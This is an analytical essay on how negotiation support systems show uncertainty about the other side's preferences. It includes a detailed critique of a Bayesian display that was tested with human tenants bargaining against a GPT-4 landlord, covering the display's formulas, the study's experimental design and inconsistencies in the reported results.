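Koeman, Hindriks and colleagues (2021), in *How to Recognize and Explain Bidding Strategies in Negotiation Support Systems*, say that the chart is wrong if the estimate of the other side's preferences is wrong, and that the suggested bids and the advice on accepting depend on the same estimate. They also discuss how a user should interpret a bid below the estimated frontier. The other side may not have noticed that a better deal exists, may want something different from what the system estimated, or may be acting unpredictably on purpose. In the first case the landlord should point out the better deal, and in the second the landlord should distrust the chart, but the bid appears at the same point on the chart in both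 cases.

The chart would be more useful if it showed the range of utilities each deal might have for the tenant. Suppose the landlord's evidence is consistent with the tenant putting any weight from 0.3 to 0.8 on rent. The tenant's utility for $1,800 for three years equals that weight, so its dot would become a vertical line from 0.3 to 0.8. The dot for $1,900 for two years would stay a dot, because that deal is worth 0.50 to the tenant whatever the weights are. The landlord could then see that the three-year deal might suit the tenant very well. Since it is also the better of the two for the landlord, the landlord has a good reason to propose it first.

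Even these lines would not show that the tenant's utilities for the two deals are linked. The line for $2,000 for one year would run from 0.2 to 0.7, and a landlord might imagine that the tenant's utilities for both deals are at the top of their ranges. That is impossible, because a tenant who puts more weight on rent must put less on the length of the lease.

### The claim that current tools only describe

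*From Overload to Convergence*, by Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, argues that current negotiation tools display offers with descriptive methods such as confidence bands or heuristic filtering, but "lack frameworks for managing uncertainty about opponent preferences". It adds that users get too little help with tracking the space of possible agreements, judging overall progress and noticing when an AI opponent behaves inconsistently.

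The two works cited for the main complaint give it little direct support. *Comparing The Accuracy of Frequentist and Bayesian Models in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Johnson and Gratch, 2021) compares how accurately two kinds of model estimate preferences. That accuracy matters to anyone building an interface, but the paper does not survey what interfaces show their users.

The other work, Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2017), *The heuristics and biases in using the negotiation support systems*, is closer to the subject because it concerns how people use these systems. In a related paper, Kersten, Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2018) found that Inspire users preparing for online negotiations relied on mental shortcuts and made errors when they scored their own preferences. This problem is different from uncertainty about the other side, but both would affect the Pocket Negotiator's chart. A mistake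 about the user's own weights would move the dots along one axis, and a mistake about the other side's weights would move them along the other.

Inspire's graph and the Pocket Negotiator's chart fit the complaint fairly well, because neither shows how uncertain the other side's preferences are. Neither has confidence bands, which would improve on a single dot. However, Koeman and colleagues had addressed one of the other gaps five years earlier by adding a mechanism to the Pocket Negotiator that detects when a bid doesn't fit the strategy the user expects.

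Their mechanism classifies each move as a concession, a selfish move or no real change, and compares it with the move that the user's guess about the opponent's strategy would predict. For example, if the user thinks the opponent is playing tit-for-tat and the opponent answers a concession with a selfish move, the system flags the mismatch. One version explained why the move didn't fit the user's guess, and another named strategies that would fit better.

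Koeman and colleagues tested both versions online by asking people to identify which of four strategies a software opponent was using. Participants were right 44% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Those who saw the names of better-fitting strategies scored 15.3% higher, while explanations of what didn't fit made no significant difference. This suggests that people benefit more from seeing the alternatives than from being told that their current guess looks wrong. However, participants knew both sides' preferences from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same approach would help when preferences are uncertain.

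### Four questions to ask of an interface

"Descriptive" is a vague label for a tool that learns from offers and recommends bids, as the Pocket Negotiator does. Four questions make the complaint easier to check:

- Does the interface hold more than one plausible profile of the other side?
- Does it update them with each offer?
- Does it show which issue is least certain?
- Does it help the user reduce that uncertainty or allow for it?

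The table applies them to the systems above and to IAGO, the platform used in Johnson's study. IAGO is a platform for research and practice in which users negotiate with a software agent. Its screen has separate controls for exchanging offers and exchanging information about preferences.

| Interface | Several profiles | Updates with each offer | Least certain issue | Help with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
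| Inspire | No | No | No | After a deal, it checks both sides' ratings for a better one |
| Pocket Negotiator | Not on the screen | Yes, but only one estimate | No | Before the bidding, it prompts users to explore the other side's interests |
| Pocket Negotiator with strategy explanations | Several strategies, but not several profiles | Yes, for strategies | No | It can name other strategies that fit the bids |
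| IAGO | No | No | No | Users can ask about preferences |

The complaint is strongest on the first and third questions. None of these screens shows a user two different tenants who might have made the same offers, or marks the lease as the issue to find out about. The complaint is overstated on the fourth, because every system gives some help, although none directs it at whatever is most uncertain. The Pocket Negotiator, for instance, encourages users to talk to the other side and revise their profiles before the bidding starts, but it doesn't tell the landlord after three offers that the tenant's weight on rent is still a guess.

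IAGO's button for asking the right question might help a user more than a better chart of the bids would, at least if the answers are honest. Against most of the agents in Johnson's study, a model that used only the agents' statements was more accurate than one that used only their offers. *From Overload to Convergence* describes a different kind of help, a display built on Bayesian updating, and reports a test of it with people.

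### The case for a plain screen

A designer might have good reason to leave uncertainty off the screen. Negotiators are already reading offers, composing replies and watching the clock. Kersten and colleagues found that Inspire users made errors during preparation, when they had only their own preferences to think about. Weighing a distribution over the other side's preferences during the talks would demand a lot more of them.

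People also misread probabilities. For *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"* (2005), Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what such a forecast means. It means that rain follows three out of ten days like today. A majority chose that answer only in New York. People in the four European cities preferred the idea that it would rain 30% of the time. A landlord who reads that there is "a 70% chance that rent matters more" could easily make a similar mistake and treat the uncertainty as an issue weight, concluding that rent makes up 70% of the tenant's utility.

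The simple version of the Pocket Negotiator seems to work, too. Jonker and colleagues had half of their participants negotiate with its support and half without, all with the same preferences and against the same software opponent. In most cases the supported group did at least as well as the unsupported group, and most participants found the system useful. Jonker and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to say how large the benefit was or how much of it came from the chart.

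When a system offers a bid at the press of a button, some users will send it without asking what it is based on, and feeling helped won't protect them from a bad suggestion. In the experiment by Koeman and colleagues, participants who felt more assisted were also more sure of their answers, but neither feeling was associated with more correct answers. Participants who made more bids answered correctly more often but were less sure. Those who said they knew more about negotiation felt surer and better assisted, but did not answer more accurately.

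This worry applies more to confident advice than to showing uncertainty. In *Understanding Uncertainty* (2023), Prabhudesai and colleagues had 17 people without a mathematical background think aloud while they used decision-support software. When the software showed how uncertain its predictions were, the participants slowed down, thought more analytically and relied on the software less. Slowing down is a drawback in a negotiation with a deadline, though probably a small one for someone who will make only five or ten offers.

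The form of the display also matters. Fernandes and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to leave for a bus, using several displays of its likely arrival time. One display showed 50 dots, each representing an equally likely arrival time, so that people could count dots instead of interpreting a percentage. Decisions made with this display earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than those made with no information about uncertainty. Written statements of probability helped less.

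A support system could use the same idea by drawing 20 possible tenants, all consistent with the offers so far, and colouring the 14 who care more about rent. Each tenant would have a complete set of weights, so the drawing would also preserve the links between issues that separate lines on a chart would lose. However, its accuracy would depend on the model behind it. A Bayesian agent that assumed the wrong concession rate would draw nearly all 20 tenants alike, and a landlord would find that more convincing than a single dot.

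Unlike a bus, a tenant might bluff or change plans because someone is watching, so results from transport can't settle how a negotiator would use such a display.

A verbal explanation may be enough for a person who has seen only three offers. Koeman and colleagues cite an argument that explanations from AI should be selective and avoid probabilities, and their own experiment supported naming the alternatives. After the tenant briefly offered $1,900, the Pocket Negotiator could display a note like this: "The tenant offered a higher rent and then withdrew it. Rent may matter a great deal to them, or they may just be trying things out. Proposing $1,800 for three years would help you find out." The landlord would learn which issue is in doubt and what to do about it, without having to read any probabilities.

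## A Bayesian display tested with human negotiators

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai argue that existing interfaces don't help users manage uncertainty, and built their own display for *From Overload to Convergence* (2026). It estimates which options an AI landlord might accept on each issue and shows them to a human tenant in shades of green. The AIT Brain Lab, the group behind the work, says the paper won a best paper award at CHI, a major conference on human–computer interaction.

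The tool is meant for negotiations with more issues than a person can comfortably follow, and there is good evidence that people have such a limit.

### How many issues people can follow

Extra issues give two people more to trade but also more to keep track of. Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pooled experiments covering 38,063 negotiations in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* to find out which effect is stronger. Up to three issues, the number of issues made no significant difference to joint gains, the value the two sides create together. Beyond three, joint gains fell as issues were added. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal did not depend on the number of issues.

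This result comes from comparing experiments that used different tasks, and the tasks with many issues may have been harder in other ways. It also concerns people bargaining with people. In *Seeking unpublished studies on integrative negotiations*, Warsitzka (2019) asked for laboratory experiments with real participants and no simulated counterparts.

One reason for the decline may be that people break a long list of issues into small groups and settle each group separately. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) describes four experiments, with a total sample of 815, in which negotiators who faced more issues formed more groups with only a few issues in each. Issues they could have traded against each other ended up in different groups, and the agreements were worse. For example, a tenant who settles the rent and deposit before discussing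 the length of the lease can no longer offer a longer lease in return for a lower rent.

Grouping issues can also help if it keeps the right ones together. *Structuring success* proposes an agenda that divides the negotiation into packages, each small enough to handle but large enough to allow trades within it. Grouping issues this way doesn't require a running estimate of the other side's preferences.

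### What the tenant sees

In Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's system, the tenant chats with a landlord played by GPT-4, which is instructed to maximise its own score. The tenant can always see a table showing how many points each option is worth to them. The display adds a grid, with a row for each issue and a column for each of its seven options, and a horizontal bar that sums up the whole negotiation.

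After each exchange, the system does the following:

1. A second copy of GPT-4 reads the messages and records which option each side has proposed on each issue.
2. The tool updates a probability for every option of every issue.
3. It colours the grid, with a stronger green for options that seem within reach and are good enough for the tenant.
4. It redraws the bar, which narrows as the range of likely agreements shrinks and moves towards green as that range becomes better for the tenant.

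In a pilot study, two people checked every reading from the first step and found no mistakes. But in this step the model is instructed to drop conditions. If the landlord writes "I could do $1,900 if you sign for two years", the tool records the $1,900 but not that it depends on a two-year lease.

### From an offer to a probability

The tool treats each issue separately. All seven options start with the same probability, and after each offer the tool calculates

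new probability ∝ likelihood × boundary factor × old probability × consistency weight

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The likelihood is 0.8C for the option the landlord has just proposed, 0.4 for the options next to it and 0.1 for all others. C is a score for how consistently the landlord has behaved, with 1 meaning perfectly consistent.

The boundary factor is 1 for options between the lowest and highest that the landlord has proposed. Outside that range, it is the variance of the landlord's offers divided by 3, so it is small when the offers are close together.

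The example in the paper's appendix concerns which utilities the rent should include. The landlord has proposed options 4, 5, 4, 5 and 5. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai set C to 1 and the variance to 0.25. This variance makes the boundary factor about 0.08 for every option except 4 and 5. The table compares their result with the one their own likelihood rule gives.

| Option | Old probability | Boundary factor | Likelihood in the example | New probability in the example | Likelihood under the rule | New probability under the rule |
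|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.1 | below 0.01 | 0.1 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.1 | below 0.01 | 0.1 | below 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.1 | below 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 | below 0.01 | 0.1 | below 0.01 |

The example gives option 4 the full 0.8 because the landlord proposed it recently, but under the rule, only the latest proposal gets that value. The example also wrongly treats option 3 as a neighbour of option 5. The software may follow the example, the rule or neither.

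The old probabilities don't follow from the rule either. After the first four offers, the likelihoods alone would give options 4 and 5 a probability of 0.49 each, about twice what the example assumes.

On the screen, none of this makes any difference. For options inside the limits that are worth enough to the tenant, the strength of the green is

2 × probability × √(boundary confidence) × (1 + consistency)

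up to a maximum of 0.6. Boundary confidence is 1 minus the boundary factor for options outside the limits, so here it is 0.92, and the example puts consistency at 0.86. With these values, any probability above about 0.17 produces the maximum. Option 5 is therefore equally green at 0.52 and at 0.68. If option 4 is also worth enough to the tenant, it gets exactly the same green, although the tool considers option 5 more than twice as likely under the printed rule.

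The cap keeps the grid readable but removes most of the information about uncertainty that the update was supposed to provide. The formula also checks only whether an option reaches a minimum value for the tenant, which is 55 points in the example, so an option worth 55 and one worth 100 can look the same.

### A trust meter that cancels out

The consistency weight is supposed to reduce the influence of an erratic landlord. For the landlord's offers it is 0.7 × (1 + consistency), capped at 1. The tool multiplies all seven options by this number and then rescales them to add up to 1, so the weight cancels and doesn't affect the probabilities.

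A weight has an effect only if it changes how the options compare with each other. One standard way to do this is to raise each likelihood to the power of the weight. With a weight of 0.5, the likelihoods 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 would become 0.89, 0.63 and 0.32. A first offer in the middle of the range would then increase the proposed option's probability from 0.14 to 0.26 instead of 0.40.

Consistency still affects the display in two other ways. It changes the strength of the green, though the cap often hides this, and it enters the likelihood through C. The second effect can backfire, because if C falls below 0.5, the option the landlord has just proposed gets a likelihood below 0.4, less than its neighbours get.

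The tenant's own offers have a lower weight, starting at 0.3, which cancels in the same way. If the tool also updates on those offers, as the separate weight suggests, it counts the tenant's demands at full weight as evidence of what the landlord will accept.

### What the probabilities leave out

The problems are easiest to see with the rents from the experiment. Suppose the landlord asks for $2,300, then $2,200, then $2,100, and C is 1. The last column shows the likelihood rule's result before any boundary factor is applied.

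| Rent | Points for tenant | Points for landlord | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,300 | 5 | 110 | 0.16 |
| $2,200 | 20 | 95 | 0.64 |
| $2,100 | 40 | 75 | 0.16 |
| $2,000 | 55 | 55 | 0.02 |
| $1,900 | 70 | 35 | below 0.01 |
| $1,800 | 85 | 15 | below 0.01 |
| $1,700 | 95 | 5 | below 0.01 |

The seven probabilities have to add up to 1, as if only one rent could be acceptable, so $2,300 gets a probability of 0.16 even though the landlord would obviously accept it. A landlord who would accept $2,000 would also accept every higher rent, so the numbers can't be chances of acceptance. They make more sense as a forecast of the rent the two sides will agree on, though a poor one, because the landlord is coming down by $100 at a time and the tenant has no reason to go back to $2,200.

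The rule also ignores the order of the offers. A landlord who started at $2,100 and raised the rent to $2,300 would produce the same table. In effect, the tool counts how often the landlord has proposed each option or one next to it, much like a frequency model, and it can't learn anything from a concession.

The boundary factor further lowers the probability of options the landlord hasn't offered yet. If the tool applied it to the last offer alone, the probability of $2,000 would fall from 0.02 to about 0.005, too low to produce a visible green. If the tenant's minimum for rent were 55 points, as it is for utilities, the three rents the landlord has offered would not qualify for green either. The whole row would then be blank, although $2,000 might well be the landlord's next offer.

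The example about utilities may contain a similar case. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai say option 6 is the best option on that issue for the two sides together. If the example numbers the options the same way, option 6 lies just outside the limits and the tool gives it a probability of 0.01.

Applied as written, the formulas can leave the display stuck on one option. A single offer has no variance, so the boundary factor for every other option would be zero. The tool multiplies the old probability into the new one, so an option whose probability is zero stays at zero whatever the landlord proposes later. The software must avoid this somehow, perhaps by waiting for several offers, but a landlord who repeated the same rent for several rounds would cause the same problem.

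### No weights, and little need for them

With seven issues, the tool keeps only 49 probabilities because it leaves out issue weights and complete preference profiles, the hardest part of the problem. It therefore can't estimate whether the landlord cares more about the rent or the lease. Like other methods that keep a separate distribution for each issue, it also loses the links between issues.

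The tenant's minimum on each issue can also get in the way of trades, because a trade always includes something one side would rather not give, and the minimum hides those options. In the experiment's payoff tables, the middle options are $2,000 in rent, a deposit of one and a half months' rent and a 15-month lease. This deal gives the tenant 170 points and the landlord 165. If the tenant pays a deposit of three months' rent in return for a six-month lease, each side gets 175. But the larger deposit is worth only 10 points to the tenant, so the grid would never colour it if the minimum were anywhere near 55.

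These shortcomings did little harm to the tool's results in the experiment. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai describe the preferences as equally weighted, and the tables for these three issues roughly agree. On each issue, the gap between the best and worst options is 80 to 100 points for the tenant and 85 to 105 for the landlord. Negotiators therefore had much more to gain from bargaining hard than from finding good trades. Every possible deal on the three issues is worth between 315 and 355 points to the two sides together, while the tenant's own points can range from 25 to 295.

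### The bar and entropy

The bar shows how favourable the likely agreements are to the tenant. For each issue, the tool averages the tenant's points over the options within the landlord's limits. It then adds up these averages and divides the total by the most points the tenant could get. If rent were the only issue and the landlord had offered $2,300, $2,200 and $2,100, the result would be 21.7/95, or 23%, near the red end. The calculation uses only the tenant's points, so a bar in the middle doesn't mean the two sides are doing equally well.

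Parmar and Silpasuwanchai describe the red end as high entropy and favourable to the AI, and the green end as low entropy and favourable to the human. But low entropy doesn't always favour the human, since a negotiation can close in on a deal that is terrible for the tenant. The formula for the bar's position uses points, not entropy, and the formulas for the probabilities and the shading don't use entropy either. The width depends on a "convergence ratio" and can't fall below one seventh of the full bar. This minimum suggests that the width reflects how many of the seven options are still within the limits, rather than how the probability is spread among them.

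The tool could easily calculate entropy for every row and highlight the issue where the landlord's position is least clear. In the utilities example, entropy falls from 2.81 bits with seven equally likely options to 1.07 bits under the printed rule.

### Eight negotiations with an AI landlord

Parmar and Silpasuwanchai recruited 32 people aged 22 to 45, all with some experience of negotiating a rental. Each person negotiated over one, three, five and seven issues without the display, and then again with it. The order of the four issue counts varied between participants. The tenant always made the first offer, and each negotiation was limited to 15 rounds or 15 minutes. Participants received the equivalent of $10 and could earn up to $30 more for good results.

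Without the display, people's payoffs stayed about as high with three issues as with one, then fell sharply as the number of issues grew further. The table gives the changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two means measured in standard deviations.

| Number of issues | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | rose by 0.67 | rose by 0.19 |
| From 3 to 5 | fell by 1.12 | fell by 0.18 |
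| From 5 to 7 | fell by 0.97 | fell by 0.23 |

Only the two large falls were statistically significant, although the first rise came close (p = 0.054). Payoffs with the display still drifted down after three issues, and a test with 32 people could easily fail to detect a drift of that size, but the difference between the two conditions is large.

Agreements were also closer to the Pareto frontier with the display, by 0.09 payoff units with one issue, 5.50 with three, 8.94 with five and 12.4 with seven. People needed fewer turns, started typing sooner and went back to earlier positions less often. They made smaller concessions and found the longer negotiations less demanding. They gave the system a high usability score of 81 out of 100.

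### Practice or display?

Everyone negotiated four times without the display and then four times with it, so anything they learned in the first four negotiations could have helped them in the last four. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai chose this order because, they argue, people who had used the display could not then negotiate as if they had never seen it, so their results without it would not be a true baseline. They add that people normally use a basic system before an advanced one. They also list the fixed order as one of the study's limitations.

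Their worry about contamination is reasonable, but it applies equally to practice. The payoff tables cover 16 issues, exactly enough for one set of negotiations over one, three, five and seven issues. Eight negotiations need 32, so people must have negotiated some issues more than once. Unless the researchers changed the payoffs in between, a tenant who had seen the landlord give way on the deposit could remember that the second time, which is what the grid is supposed to help people do.

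The larger improvement with more issues doesn't prove that the display helped, because practice would also help most in the hardest negotiations. Tiredness, on the other hand, would have made the display look worse than it was. Adding a second group that did all eight negotiations without the display would have made it possible to measure both effects, without needing anyone to forget what they had learned from the display.

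The display combines a record of the landlord's offers, the tenant's own minimums and a Bayesian update, but the experiment also did not test these parts separately. In the utilities example, assuming option 4 meets the tenant's minimum, the finished row shows options 4 and 5 in the same strong green and no visible colour elsewhere. A grid that coloured every acceptable option the landlord had proposed would look identical. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai accept that simpler methods might provide some of the same benefits and suggest comparing them in future work.

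### Lost value or lost ground?

In the rental experiment, the tenant's own payoff fell after three issues. The meta-analysis by Warsitzka and colleagues found a similar fall, but in joint gains. The number of issues had no significant effect on the two sides' joint payoff in the rental experiment. If that total held steady while the tenants got less, the landlord must have got more. The exact position of the drop is also uncertain, because the experiment had no negotiations over two, four or six issues.

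People may have lost track of the issues and given away too much, which is roughly the explanation Parmar and Silpasuwanchai prefer. Another possible explanation is that the tenants always went first. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a meta-analysis with two further experiments, found that ambitious first offers lead to much better agreements for the people who make them, but that the effect shrinks as issues are added. Some of the tenants' lead in the short negotiations may therefore have come from their opening offers. First offers mainly affect how the two sides divide the value, which would fit a falling payoff for the tenant and a steady total.

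The same figures give reason to doubt the claim that the display doesn't redistribute value. The display raised the joint payoff overall, so some of its benefit was a gain for the two sides combined. But its benefit to the tenant grew significantly with the number of issues, while its effect on the joint payoff did not. At least some of the tenant's extra benefit in negotiations with more issues therefore probably came from the landlord. That may be fine when the landlord is a program instructed to maximise its own score, but if two people both used the display, they could not both gain this way.

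### Inconsistencies in the results

The paper contradicts itself about how long people took. The results section reports that the display substantially reduced chat time in the more complex negotiations, but the discussion says it made the conversations longer. The discussion explains this with a theory that people felt less rushed because the display had raised their expectations. Since the theory assumes longer conversations, there is no reason to accept it without knowing which section is correct.

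In the main results table, the rows for time pressure and confidence have identical statistics, including an F value of 739.50 for the number of issues. Two separate questionnaire measures would not agree to that many digits, so at least one row must be a copying error, and the results for that measure are missing.

Some of the effects are also surprisingly large. Apart from stable differences between participants, the number of issues accounts for 96% of the variation in how mentally demanding they found the unaided negotiations. An effect that large is plausible for the number of turns, since more issues take longer to discuss, but ratings from 32 people are usually much noisier.

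None of this shows that the display failed. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai fixed its settings before they collected the data, so they could not have tuned it to fit the results. Their revised paper includes the complete instructions for both copies of GPT-4 and a link to all the payoff tables, so other researchers could repeat the study fairly easily. Nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

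### The display against the four questions

The display shows a range of options for each issue, which gives a tenant more information than a single dot on a chart. But it doesn't show several plausible profiles of the landlord, so the tenant can't use it to compare a landlord who cares about rent with one who cares about the lease.

Like the Pocket Negotiator, it updates with every offer, but it shows only indirectly which issue is least certain. A tenant can compare the widths of the green bands, but a band may be narrow because the landlord's position is clear, because the landlord has made only one or two offers, or because the tenant's own minimum has removed most of the options.

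The display narrows the search, which people apparently found useful, but it doesn't suggest offers that would reveal more about the landlord's preferences. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai avoided such advice because they wanted users to keep control of their decisions. They would have the system point out, for example, that both sides keep proposing options of little value, but not recommend a particular rent. A hint such as "you have not yet tested whether the landlord would lower the deposit for a longer lease" would stay within that rule, but the tool would need some estimate of the issue weights to choose the right hint.
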